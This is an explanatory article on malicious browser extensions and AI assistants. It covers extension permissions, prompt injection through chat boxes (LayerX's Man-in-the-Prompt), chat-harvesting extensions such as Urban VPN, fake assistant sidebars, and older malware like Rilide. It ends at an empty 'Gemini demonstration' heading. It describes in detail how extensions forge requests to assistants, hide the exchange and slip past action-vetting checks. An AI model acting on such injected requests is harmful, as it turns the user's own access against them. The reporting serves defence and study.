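# Malicious browser extensions that hide instructions for AI assistants, and how they differ from ordinary extension malware

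## How extensions and AI assistants share a browser

A hidden-instruction extension is a browser extension that secretly supplies instructions to an AI assistant in the same browser. Browser extensions are small programs that people add to a browser for tasks such as blocking advertisements, storing passwords or checking spelling. AI assistants are language-model products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and many can now search a user's mail, open documents and operate websites. An extension that can feed text to such an assistant may be able to use the assistant's access without having that access itself. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's legitimate authority induces it to act for them.

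Researchers published demonstrations of the attack in 2025 and 2026, but malicious extensions are much older. MITRE ATT&CK's *Software Extensions*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists several that steal passwords, cookies and financial data with no AI involved. Newer chat-harvesting extensions copy people's conversations with AI assistants but give the assistants no instructions. All these extensions rely on the permissions that browsers give them.

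### The parts of an extension

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Brave and Perplexity's Comet are all built on Chromium, an open-source browser project, so they share one extension design. The core of an extension is its manifest, a configuration file that *The Phantom Extension* (Bouchahoua, 2025) describes as the extension's blueprint. The manifest lists the extension's name and version, the permissions it requests, and the scripts to run and where they run.

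A content script is the part of an extension that runs inside a web page. When a browser loads a page, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a live tree of everything on the page, including paragraphs, buttons, and text boxes with whatever the user has typed in them. The page's own code changes what is on screen by changing this tree, and a content script can do the same. It can copy or rewrite a paragraph, fill in a box, or press a button. According to Google's *Content scripts*, the browser inserts the script into every page whose address matches a pattern the developer lists in the manifest, and the developer can choose to have it inserted before any of the page's own scripts run.

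Chrome runs an extension's content scripts in an "isolated world", where they have their own variables but share the page's DOM. Despite the name, this does not protect the page from the extension. According to Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ*, the main purpose is to keep variable names from colliding, and the little protection it provides is for the extension against the page.

The background worker, which Chrome calls a "service worker", does not belong to any page. Google notes that it cannot access the DOM, but it can use browser functions such as cookies, tabs and network requests. The worker and the content script exchange messages, so the script can copy text from a page and send it to the worker, and the worker can send back text for the script to write into the page.

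### Permissions, warnings and updates

An extension's manifest can request specific browser functions, such as reading the browsing history, and the right to run on specific websites, which is called a host permission. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, a host permission lets the extension read cookies for those sites, watch and redirect their network traffic, fetch data from them in the background, and insert content scripts on demand.

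Chrome shows the user a list of warnings before installing an extension. For access to a single site, the warning names the site, as in "Read and change your data on google.com". For access to every site, an older Google guide, *Declare permissions and warn users*, gives the wording "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". These warnings describe what an extension can do but don't show what its developer intends, so a spelling checker and a password thief that run on the same sites produce the same warning.

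Many functions produce no warning. Google's *Permissions* lists none for inserting scripts, observing web requests or reading cookies. Chromium omits such warnings on the grounds that functions like these work only on sites the extension can already access, and the user has seen a warning for that access.

LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a report by a browser-security company, describes extensions that can write into an AI chat box "without any special permissions", a phrase that recurs in accounts of attacks on assistants. The phrase is accurate about the manifest, which can leave its permission lists empty and still name a chat website as a place to run a content script. But it is misleading about what the user agreed to, because Chromium shows the same "Read and change your data" warning at installation for either kind of request. An extension can also get temporary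 access to a page, with no warning beforehand, when the user clicks on the extension. Chromium would count access to a site's data by any other route as a security bug.

The permissions a user grants to an extension also carry over to later versions. Chrome checks for updates at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, and installs them without asking the user once the extension's background worker has stopped and none of the extension's own windows are open. If an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. An update that stays within the existing permissions doesn't need the user's approval, whatever the new code does. A developer who turns dishonest, or a thief who takes over a developer's account, can therefore use every permission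 that users granted to the earlier version.

An extension's behaviour can change even without an update. Google's store rules require developers to put all program logic in the package they submit, but the Chromium project concedes that the browser cannot enforce this, since an extension can download plain data and interpret it as commands.

### The same-origin policy and its exception

A browser can have a bank, a mailbox and an unknown blog open at the same time, and the same-origin policy limits each site's access to the others. An origin consists of a scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so mail.google.com and docs.google.com are separate origins even though Google runs both. A page may generally embed material from another origin, such as an image, but Google's *Same-origin policy* explains that the page's scripts may not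 read that material.

Extensions are a deliberate exception to the rule that stops one site from reading another's data. A content script runs inside the page, so it can read that page freely. Google's *Cross-origin network requests* explains that the script's requests to other sites are still bound by the page's origin, but the background worker is exempt for any site where the extension has host permission. In *Clarification*, Elderson (2026) asked the Chromium extensions mailing list about a script on Google Docs that fetched data from Gmail. Oliver Dunk of Google's extensions team replied that the script alone should not be able to read the response, but a background page with host permission for Gmail could. Elderson also asked whether copying a whole private document and sending it to an outside server was intended behaviour, and Dunk replied that it sounded like it. Chrome has no separate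 permission for exporting data, and a user who accepts the install warning allows full access to the site.

Chromium's developers give extensions broad access because useful extensions need it. A password manager has to read passwords, for example, and the developers see very little data that they could block every extension from reading. They therefore give extensions more privileges than the pages they run on, and let extensions override a page's own security rules. But extensions can't read or change the browser's settings pages, and they can read files on the computer's disk only if the user turns on a separate switch or shares a file with them.

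### Three places for an assistant

The simplest setup is an assistant on a chat website, such as ChatGPT's. The assistant can use what the user types or uploads, and any accounts the user has connected. The prompt box is usually part of the page's DOM, as LayerX points out, so any extension with access to the site can read the box, write in it and read the answers. The same is true of some assistants that look more like built-in features. Google's Gemini panel in Gmail and Google Docs is code added to those pages, so an extension that runs on them can reach it. Through the panel, Gemini can access the user's mail, contacts and documents, including files that colleagues have shared.

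Other assistants sit in a panel built into the browser. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas among these AI browsers. The assistant is a browser agent, meaning it can read the page on the user's screen and carry out tasks there. It can also have powers that no ordinary web page has. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) lists access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone for the Gemini panel. SecurityWeek reports that an extension is allowed to alter Gemini's traffic when the user opens Gemini as a website in a tab. Extensions are not supposed to have access to the panel, but a flaw that Google fixed in January 2026 had given it to them.

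Browser agents also weaken the same-origin policy because they keep a record of what they have read and can carry information from one site to the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five agentic browsers and found that all of them sometimes wrote private data from one site into another, in some cases with no attacker present. The attackers in these tests controlled web pages and had no extension installed, but an extension that can edit pages could plant the same attack on a site the user trusts.

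An assistant can also be an extension itself, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. It holds permissions like any other extension, and needs broad ones to click and type across the web. Anthropic adds its own restrictions. At the end of 2025, Wiz's *Agentic Browser Security* listed site-by-site permissions, a block on high-risk sites such as banks, and mandatory confirmation before the assistant publishes or shares data.

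Each extension has its own origin, so a second extension can't simply read or fill in the assistant's panel, but it can change the pages the assistant reads. It may also be able to send the assistant messages, because the Chromium documentation describes a manifest entry for communication with an extension from outside. If the assistant accepts messages from a particular website, another extension can impersonate that site by running code in its page. Google's guidance warns developers about forged messages from malicious pages, and the same caution applies to messages forged by extensions.

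### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that its user did not give. It is possible because a model receives its developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material it has looked up as one body of text, with no reliable way to separate instructions it should follow from material it should only read.

Most research concerns instructions planted in content. An attacker writes a command into a web page, comment or email, and an assistant reads it while doing other work. TechRadar's *Google adds prompt injection defenses to Chrome* calls this indirect prompt injection and gives an incoming email as its example. The attack succeeds only if the model treats that content as a command, which vendors try to prevent. Anthropic scans untrusted content with classifiers. Google uses a second model to vet each action that Gemini in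 Chrome proposes, and Brave's assistant compares the agent's plan with what the user asked for.

An extension can plant instructions in content too, by editing a page before the assistant reads it. It can also enter them where the user types requests. LayerX found that text entered this way in the Gemini panel behaves like any other query. The model receives the text as the user's request, so it isn't mistaking content for instructions. A check that compares the assistant's actions with the user's wishes could only compare them with the forged request. A confirmation prompt could still stop the attack if the user sees it and the extension can't click it.

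Browser makers also treat hidden instructions from websites differently from those added by extensions. Google wants security reports when a website's hidden text makes Chrome's AI act without the user's consent, according to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*. Chromium's developers consider it intended behavior for an extension to change a page it has permission to change.

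### One request from keyboard to answer

Suppose an office worker asks the Gemini panel beside their Gmail inbox to summarise today's mail. An extension with access to Gmail could intervene at several points.

1. The worker types the request, and the words enter the page's DOM. A content script can read them, add to them or enter a request of its own. LayerX found that this works even when the panel is closed.
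2. The page sends the request to Google's servers. An extension with the right network permissions can watch, block or redirect it. Encryption is no obstacle, because the extension works inside the browser, where the traffic is still readable.
3. Gemini gathers the day's messages under the worker's own access rights. This happens on Google's servers, where no extension runs. The sender of any of those messages may have planted instructions in it, however.
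4. The model writes its answer. If the request, genuine or forged, also calls for shared documents or contacts, Gemini can look those up as well.
5. The answer returns and the page adds it to the DOM. A content script can read it, alter it or hide it, and can hand a copy to the background worker for exfiltration, that is, for sending to the attacker.

The extension in this example could have read the open messages without Gemini, but a forged request in the panel can also return the contents of the worker's files in Google Drive. A content script on mail.google.com can't open those files itself, and the install warning mentioned only Gmail.

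Gemini in Chrome is a panel built into the browser. It keeps the request and the answer outside the DOM of any web page, so a content script can't access them unless the browser has a flaw. An extension can still add text to the Gmail page before the panel reads it. If the worker uses Claude in Chrome, the page is exposed in the same way, and so is any channel on which the assistant accepts messages.

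## Extension malware without AI: the Cyberhaven compromise and Rilide

In the Cyberhaven compromise of December 2024, attackers took over a trusted extension and used it to collect Facebook account data. Rilide, a malicious extension that researchers discovered in 2023, steals passwords and cryptocurrency. It also rewrites web pages and emails to deceive the people reading them.

### How attackers took over Cyberhaven's extension

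Cyberhaven sells data-security software that includes a Chrome extension. On December 24, 2024, an employee opened a phishing email sent to the extension's public support address. The email led to a genuine Google page for authorizing an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The page was part of Google's normal procedure for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an outside application certain rights over an account without sharing their password. The application belonged to the attackers, and when the employee approved it, they gained the right to publish new versions of Cyberhaven's extension.

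The employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter setting for high-risk accounts. Neither helped, because Google did not ask for a second factor during the approval, according to Cyberhaven (2024). The company's chief executive, Ting (2024), wrote in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that credentials had been compromised, but the technical analysis found that the attackers had not obtained the employee's Google credentials.

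The attackers added their own code to a clean version of the extension and submitted it as version 24.10.4. The Chrome Web Store reviewed and approved it, and customers' browsers began to install it automatically.

The new code included a background worker and a content script. The worker downloaded a configuration file from the attackers' server, which specified a website to target and an address for the stolen data. The content script then collected data on that website. On the compromised machines that Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the script took their access token, a string that lets whoever holds it make requests as that user. The malware used Facebook's programming interface to look up the user's account details, business accounts and advertising accounts, and sent everything to the attackers along with their Facebook cookies.

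Each time the user clicked the mouse on Facebook, the script also checked the page's images for a QR code. If it found one, it sent the image's address to the attackers. Cyberhaven believes this was meant to help them get past captchas or two-factor checks.

### How long it lasted and how many people it reached

The malicious version was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on December 25 until 2:50 a.m. on December 26, a little over 25 hours. Ting says the company's own security team detected it at 11:54 p.m. on December 25, but doesn't explain what alerted them. The team removed the package within an hour, and the company then sent out a clean version as an automatic update.

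The store's notices may not have reached the security team. They go to individual users, and Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) lists forwarding them to security staff among the changes the company made after the compromise.

Koi, a company that assesses the risks of extensions and other software, estimated that the malicious version reached nearly all of the extension's 400,000 users. Cyberhaven reported that the version reached only some of its customers, and according to Ting, only browsers that updated during those 25 hours were exposed. The 400,000 figure is therefore better read as an upper limit.

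Cyberhaven was one of many targets. Its final analysis cites the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified over 30 other potentially compromised extensions with more than 2.6 million users in total. John Tuckner, founder of the security firm Secure Annex, counted at least 29, with over 2.5 million users, according to SecurityWeek. Tuckner worked from indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the addresses of its servers, and found three extensions that attackers had compromised in 2023. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) also describes a months-long campaign, mainly against technology companies.

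Booz Allen Hamilton's figure of 2.6 million is the combined user base of extensions that attackers may have altered. It can include people whose browsers never received a malicious version and people who never visited a targeted site while one was running. It is a fair estimate of how many people were at risk, but nobody has established how many had data stolen. heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted* overstates the figure by reporting that the attack compromised the personal data of 2.6 million users.

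heise online lists ChatGPT keys among the wider campaign's targets. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) describes a configuration file containing ChatGPT addresses, found on a tiny share of affected machines. That file switched off the code's ability to send data, and investigators suspected that it had come accidentally from another compromised extension. The usual Facebook version did send one fixed request to a ChatGPT address, but it did nothing with the reply, and none of this activity amounts to using an assistant against its owner.

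### How Rilide steals data

Rilide reached its victims through other malware, not through an extension store. Trustwave SpiderLabs' *Rilide*, the first report to describe the extension, traces two campaigns. One used a malicious Microsoft Publisher document, and the other used a data-stealing program that criminals spread through Google advertisements and fake software installers. In both, a small loader program altered the browser's shortcuts so that opening the browser also started Rilide, which posed as a Google Drive extension.

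A newer version of Rilide requests access to every website, and its content scripts start before a page appears on screen. *Rilide malware*, Langus's analysis for IBM's fraud-prevention unit Trusteer, found that it copies all the browser's cookies as soon as it is installed. It then monitors every input field on every page. When the user fills in a field and clicks elsewhere, the content script passes the text to the background worker, which sends it to the attackers' server. On a bank's login page, Rilide gets the user name when the victim moves on to the password box, and the password when they submit the form. It can also take screenshots and return the browsing history on command.

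Many websites have a content security policy, which limits the scripts a page may run. Rilide removes this policy, then adds its own scripts to pages the attackers have chosen. Langus notes that the scripts travel through the extension's background worker, so the page makes no suspicious network request that a bank's security tools could detect.

Rilide can also relay the attackers' requests through the victim's browser. Because the requests reach a bank or trading site from that browser and with the victim's cookies, the attackers may avoid extra login checks. The developers copied this feature almost unchanged from CursedChrome, an educational proof of concept that included server software and a control panel.

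Trusteer counted more than 50,000 infected user sessions from the start of 2025, which shows that criminals were still using Rilide two years after its discovery. The count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person can account for many sessions.

### How Rilide deceives the person at the screen

Cryptocurrency exchanges often ask for an additional code before releasing money, so a thief needs more than a stolen password to empty an account. Rilide gets past this check by misleading the account's owner about what the code is for.

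While the victim is using the exchange's website, Rilide requests a withdrawal in the background. It then shows a forged device-check dialog that asks for the two-factor code needed to approve the withdrawal. The exchange may also email the victim to confirm the withdrawal. If the victim opens Gmail in the same browser, another script rewrites that email as a request to authorise a new device. The script changes both the inbox preview and the message, and copies the real authorisation code into the false text.

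Rilide edits only the copy of the email in the browser's DOM, not the original on Google's servers, so the same message opened on an uninfected phone would still mention a withdrawal. The script finds the email by its wording and layout, and Langus points out that a small change to either could break it. Langus suggests that the edit is meant to keep customers from noticing the theft, because an email about a new device is less alarming than one about a withdrawal.

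Two-factor checks work only if people know what they are approving. Rilide's victims don't know that they are approving a withdrawal for the attackers, so they act as confused deputies, using their own authority on the attackers' behalf. Extensions were deceiving people in this way before researchers showed that extensions could do the same to language models.

### Extensions that turn malicious by update

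The Cyberhaven attackers hijacked a legitimate company's extension. In other campaigns, extensions were harmless until they had many users, and then an update added malware. In 2025 Koi described 18 such extensions, ten for Chrome and eight for Edge, and named the campaign RedDirection. They included a colour picker, weather forecasts, volume boosters and an emoji keyboard, and they did what they advertised. Some had been clean for years before the update. By the time Koi investigated the colour picker, it had a verified badge, more than 100,000 installs and over 800 reviews.

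After the malicious update, the extensions sent the address of every page the user visited, along with an identifier for that user, to a remote server. The server could reply with a different address, and the extension would redirect the browser there. Koi warned that this could send people to a copy of their bank's website or a fake Zoom update. Those examples are hypothetical, but the tracking and redirect mechanism were in the code.

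Koi put the total at 2.3 million users, and Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions* (2025) attributes 1.7 million of them to Chrome's store. It is unclear whether the original developers turned dishonest or lost control of their extensions. Malwarebytes reports that researchers suspected a compromise because the extensions had been clean for long periods.

Koi later described another group, ShadyPanda, whose extensions had over 4.3 million installs. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), these extensions also behaved normally until they received malicious updates in mid-2024.

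A campaign reported in 2026 combines most of these methods. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026), written for the security company Socket, describes 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension. Socket calls the operation Superior. The attackers created 14 of the extensions and bought the other five from their owners, according to The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026). In both cases, users first had a clean version and received the malware later as an update. The malicious versions appeared in the six months before the report, but related activity goes back to February 2024.

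The most widely used of the purchased extensions restored right-clicking and copying on websites that block them. CyberInsider reports that it had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. Google removed the Chrome version, but the Edge version was still delivering malware when Socket published its findings.

Superior's extensions keep a connection open to the attackers' server and download encrypted modules from it. Socket found 16 modules in one extension. Some steal Facebook access tokens, login sessions at cryptocurrency exchanges, or what people type into forms. Others trick the user, as Rilide does. They display fake recovery pages for Ledger and Trezor, two brands of cryptocurrency wallet, that ask for the secret phrase that controls the money. They can also show a fake browser-update notice with instructions to run the attackers' commands.

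### The traits of ordinary extension malware

In all these cases, the harm comes from code the extension runs. That code may not be in the package a store reviews. Superior's modules arrive later, and Cyberhaven's altered extension got its target only from the attackers' server. But once investigators have the code, they can work out what it does by reading it. Langus could list the commands Rilide accepts, and Cyberhaven could describe the Facebook theft step by step.

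The code also acts with the extension's own permissions. Rilide's withdrawals may need a verification code from the victim, but the extension still makes the request and alters the pages itself.

Finally, the extension sends the stolen data to a server that the attackers control and try to make hard to block. Some versions of Rilide found the server's address in the transaction records of a Bitcoin wallet, and the newer version has code to fetch it from a Telegram bot. The connection still leaves evidence, and Koi found the rest of RedDirection by starting with one colour picker and following its servers and similar code, even though each extension used a different web address to look independent. Chat-harvesting extensions also send what they copy to a server that the attackers control.

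## Extensions that copy AI conversations: Urban VPN and the fake AITOPIA assistants

In July 2025, Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with millions of users, began copying their conversations with AI assistants. In December, researchers found two more extensions that did the same while posing as a chat sidebar made by the company AITOPIA. These three chat-harvesting extensions give the assistants no instructions.

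### How Urban VPN captured conversations

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through another server, which hides their IP address from the websites they visit. Urban VPN Proxy, a free VPN extension, had a 4.7-star rating from 58,000 reviews and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after its store team has reviewed an extension. Koi Security found it while scanning for extensions that could read AI conversations and send them elsewhere.

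The copying began with version 5.5.0, released on July 9, 2025, which browsers installed automatically. The extension watched the user's tabs for eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. It inserted a separate script for each service directly into the page. These scripts ran outside the isolated world that holds ordinary content scripts, so they could replace the page's functions for making network requests with their own. Every prompt then passed through the extension's code before it was sent, and every answer did so before it appeared on screen.

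The script picked out the prompts and answers, along with the time, the conversation's identifier and the name of the AI model. It passed this data to the extension's content script, which forwarded it to the background worker. The worker then compressed the data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers. This happened whether or not the VPN was connected. The extension had no setting to turn the copying off, so users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension.

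Code in this position could also change a prompt before it leaves the browser, although Koi Security describes only copying. Extensions that write their own prompts need no more access to a chat website than Urban VPN had.

### How many people it reached

Koi Security found the same code in three other products from the same publisher: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. The Chrome and Edge versions of all four had just over eight million users in total, including 7.3 million for Urban VPN Proxy.

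Koi Security describes all eight million users as affected, but the figure comes from the stores' user counts. It includes people who never opened any of the eight AI services and may count someone with two of the products twice. Antipov (2026), in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном*, also warns against assuming that every installation means a victim and says the extent of the collection is unknown.

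### What Urban VPN told its users

Urban VPN's store listing advertised an "AI protection" feature that would warn people before they sent personal data to a chatbot and check the links in its answers. During setup, a consent prompt mentioned that the extension processed "ChatAI communication" to provide such protections. But Koi Security found that the extension copied conversations even with the feature switched off, so the feature cannot explain why it collected them.

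Urban VPN disclosed more in its privacy policy, which it had updated on June 25, two weeks before the new code arrived. According to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the policy stated that the company would collect prompts and answers and could not guarantee to remove all sensitive information from them. It also allowed the company to disclose prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". Urban VPN promised to anonymise AI data before any secondary use, but the policy also allowed an affiliated company, BIScience, to receive raw browsing data, in which Urban VPN included AI conversations, and turn it into commercial products.

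BIScience is a data broker, and Google's store rules forbid developers from selling user data to data brokers. Urban VPN declared on its Chrome listing that it did not sell data to third parties outside "approved use cases". In January 2025 an anonymous researcher accused BIScience and its partners of exploiting this exception by adding features that seemed to need people's browsing history. The AI protection feature would fit that pattern, though nobody has shown that Urban VPN added it for that reason.

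Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls the case a grey area, because the company had technically disclosed the collection but few users would have expected it. That is too generous to the company when it comes to people who installed the extension before July 2025, because they received the new code in an automatic update and never saw the new consent prompt.

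It is less clear what happened to the conversations afterwards. Koi Security says that Urban VPN sold them to advertisers. The privacy policy permitted commercial use, but Antipov points out that there is no public information on how much data reached third parties or on what terms.

### Removal and legal action

Koi Security published its findings on December 15, 2025. All four products had disappeared from the Chrome store by December 18 and from the Edge store by December 23. Idan Dardikman of Koi Security told The Hacker News that outsiders could not tell whether Google had removed the Chrome versions or the developer had withdrawn them. Google had taken away their Featured badges the day before, which suggests it was at least reviewing them.

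The removal may not have lasted. In March 2026, a reply to Sharma's *Security Report* (2026), a post on the Chromium extensions mailing list, relied on a Reddit post to claim that Urban VPN was back in Google's store and ranked first in searches for VPNs.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that attorneys were investigating whether three of the extensions had captured Californians' AI chats without consent. A California resident then sued the publisher, Urban Cyber Security, in a federal case registered on December 3. The plaintiff, who also wants to represent other users, alleges that the company intercepted conversations in real time and profited from them. The company denies collecting the conversations covertly.

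### The AITOPIA imitators

AITOPIA's genuine extension lets people chat with several well-known AI models in a sidebar on any website. The company discloses in its privacy policy that it stores these chats on its servers. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions that copied the sidebar and added code to steal conversations from elsewhere in the browser. One, "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", had over 600,000 users and a Featured badge. The other, "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", had over 300,000.

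The sidebar worked, so users had little reason to be suspicious. After installation, the extension asked to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, it assigned them a tracking number and recorded the address of every page they visited. When an address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek", the extension searched the page's DOM for the elements that held the conversation and copied both sides of it. It stored the text in a database on the user's computer and sent a batch to the attackers' server every 30 minutes.

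This method is simpler than Urban VPN's because the extension reads the conversation after the page displays it and doesn't have to intercept traffic. It is probably also more fragile because, like Rilide's email script, it depends on the page's layout.

The page addresses were also valuable, because an address can contain a search query, the name of a company's internal system or a token that gives access to an account.

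The request for consent was false because a full conversation can identify the person who wrote it, and the extension linked each conversation to a tracking number. According to the first imitator's privacy policy, the extension collected no personal information and everything stayed in the browser. The second's policy disclosed the collection of anonymised data and saved chat history. A careful reader could have learned about the copying from Urban VPN's policy, but the first imitator's policy would have misled them.

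The attackers also tried to keep users who became suspicious by making each extension open a tab offering the other when it was uninstalled. They hosted their privacy policies on sites built with Lovable, an AI tool for making websites, which made the attackers harder to trace.

OX Security reported both extensions to Google on December 29, 2025, and they were still available the next day. They were gone from the store by January 27, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). The number of people affected was probably lower than the number of downloads, because the theft began only after a user agreed to the analytics request, and the extensions took conversations only from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* suggests that the two numbers could be equal.

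Secure Annex calls this practice "prompt poaching", according to Hackread's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Collecting ChatGPT and DeepSeek Data from 900,000 Users*. It differs from prompt injection because the assistant receives only what its user wrote.

### Malicious extensions with an AI theme

Many malicious extensions use AI only to attract users. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) of Palo Alto Networks looked for them among 5,551 Chrome extensions that were released between January 1 and September 15, 2025, and had AI-related keywords in their names or descriptions. They checked each developer's history and looked for unusual install counts and reviews. They also searched the code for obfuscation and for functions that download more code, and monitored which servers the extensions contacted when running. They then reviewed the suspicious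 extensions by hand.

Seetharam and colleagues found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before, just under 3 percent of the collection. Adding 187 from earlier public reports brought the total to 341. They counted 29 with a generative-AI theme and write that all 29 were among their own 154 discoveries, but their published list has 30 entries, 18 of them credited to earlier reports. Ten of those 18 come from Secure Annex's investigation of the Cyberhaven compromise, so some may be legitimate AI tools that attackers took over. The researchers also had no comparison group of extensions without an AI theme, so their figures don't show whether AI-themed extensions are more likely to be malicious.

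Their case studies show several ways to exploit interest in AI:

- **Reading email.** Supersonic AI, which had 26 users, offered to summarise emails and draft replies in Gmail and Outlook. It sent the text of every email the user opened to an outside server, and in one test this included a LinkedIn verification code. An honest email assistant might also send messages to a server for summarising, however, and the researchers document the transfer without showing what the developer did with the emails.
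- **Imitating a chatbot.** "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant" passed users' questions to the real DeepSeek and displayed its answers, while also contacting a malicious server. Its first two versions were harmless. The update that added the malicious server also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, which made the change harder for a reviewer to spot.
- **Diverting prompts.** "Perplexity Search" changed the browser's search settings so that anything typed in the address bar went first to the attackers' server. The server recorded the prompt and forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity, where the user received a normal answer.
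- **Earning commissions.** "Photoroom AI Photo Editor" opened a page with a false error message as soon as someone installed it. The page claimed that the user's version of Chrome was incompatible and offered a different browser, Opera GX, for which the attackers earned a commission on each installation. At least 68 similar extensions belonged to the same campaign.

In the Perplexity case, the attackers only recorded the prompts, although Seetharam and colleagues call the technique "prompt hijacking". None of the extensions in these case studies gave instructions to an assistant.

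### A fake assistant in the sidebar

An extension can also mislead people by imitating their AI assistant. SquareX, a browser-security company, demonstrated this in October 2025 on Perplexity's Comet browser. Its proof-of-concept extension inserts code into web pages to draw a copy of Comet's AI sidebar, and the user types questions into the copy. Because the copy is in the web page, the extension doesn't need access to the browser's own sidebar.

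The fake sidebar gives mostly sensible answers and changes the part that matters. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes three examples:

- A user asks how to sell cryptocurrency held at the exchange Binance. The instructions look convincing, but the login link leads to a phishing page that collects the user's password.
- A user asks for a file-sharing service. The sidebar recommends the attackers' site, which asks for access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive through OAuth, the authorization standard that the Cyberhaven attackers also abused.
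- A user asks how to install Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac. The steps are correct except for the installation command, which the extension has replaced with one that gives the attackers remote control of the computer.

SquareX reports that the attack also works on Atlas, Brave, Edge and Firefox. Its founder, Vivek Ramachandran, argues in a press release carried by TechIntelPro that people follow AI-generated instructions without the expertise to notice the risks. SquareX sells protection against malicious extensions, so it has a financial interest in the threat. Its demonstrations don't measure how often real users would be fooled.

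CyberInsider distinguishes the technique from prompt injection, which manipulates the AI directly. Here the user carries out the harmful step, as Rilide's victims do when they hand over a withdrawal code. Safeguards inside Comet's assistant can't prevent this, because the user is typing into a different program.

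## Man-in-the-Prompt: writing into the chat box

In July 2025, LayerX described how an extension can enter its own requests into an AI assistant and collect the answers. The company named the attack Man-in-the-Prompt, after "man in the middle", the usual term for an attacker who intercepts messages between two parties. Its researchers built proofs of concept for ChatGPT and for the Gemini panel in Gmail and Google Docs. A Man-in-the-Prompt extension can start a conversation and choose the questions itself, while chat-harvesting extensions such as Urban VPN have to wait for the user to have a conversation worth copying.

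### How an extension fills in the box

A content script can fill in the prompt box because the box is usually an ordinary text field in the page's DOM. The script also triggers the same events as someone typing and pressing Enter, so the page's own code sends the text to the AI service. Once the answer appears, the script reads it from the page.

Honest developers use the same method. *LLM-for-X* (2024) describes a research tool that offers AI writing help inside other programs. Its extension opens ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral in a background window, imitates a user entering the request, and repeatedly checks the page for new text. If the website's layout changes, the extension searches for the chat box again by details such as its name and position on the page. An extension that searches this way could keep working after some redesigns, unlike Rilide's email script.

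LayerX also points to Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, three extensions in the Chrome Web Store that save prompts and write them into chat boxes. They appear legitimate, so a store reviewer can't treat writing to a chat box as a sign of malware.

### Why the service accepts the request

Once someone signs in to an AI service, their browser identifies them by attaching proof of the login, usually a cookie, to each request. *IntegriScreen* (2020), a paper on protecting people whose computers are compromised, notes that an attacker who controls the user's side of the connection can then send any request without the user doing anything.

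*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) applies this point to language models. If an extension rewrites a prompt, the server receives a correctly formed request from a logged-in account, with no record of which words the user wrote and which the extension added. The analysis is conceptual and was not tested on a real browser, but it explains why server-side filters are of limited use. A filter can block a request that is harmful in itself, but a request to summarise the user's own mail is a normal use of the assistant.

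An extension can either change the prompt that a user is about to send or send a separate one. *Man-in-the-Prompt* (Lombardo, 2025) describes the first method, in which the extension adds hidden instructions and the user receives an apparently normal answer. However, chat websites display the user's prompt above the answer, which could reveal the change. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which describes a later attack on AI-written code, notes that attackers who use this method must keep the altered prompt out of the chat window and avoid noticeably delaying the answer. In both of LayerX's demonstrations, the extension sends a separate prompt and hides the whole exchange.

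### The ChatGPT demonstration

The attack begins when the attackers' command server sends the extension a question. The extension opens ChatGPT in a background tab, enters the question, and copies the answer to a log outside the browser. It then deletes the chat so the user won't find it in their ChatGPT history.

According to Chrome for Developers' *browser.tabs*, an extension needs no permission to open a tab and can open it in the background. The tab still appears in the tab bar, so an attentive user might notice it.

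Deleting the chat also doesn't erase evidence of the connection to the command server. Hackread's *Browser Extensions Can Exploit ChatGPT, Gemini in ‘Man in the Prompt’ Attack* quotes Mayank Kumar, an engineer at DeepTempo, who recommended looking for such connections.

LayerX's write-up doesn't specify what prompt the extension sent or what ChatGPT returned. The attack would be more useful if the user had connected a mailbox or company files to ChatGPT, because a forged prompt could retrieve information from them. Otherwise, the attackers might gain little over a simpler method, since an extension with access to ChatGPT's website can open and copy old conversations without sending a prompt.

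### The Gemini demonstration

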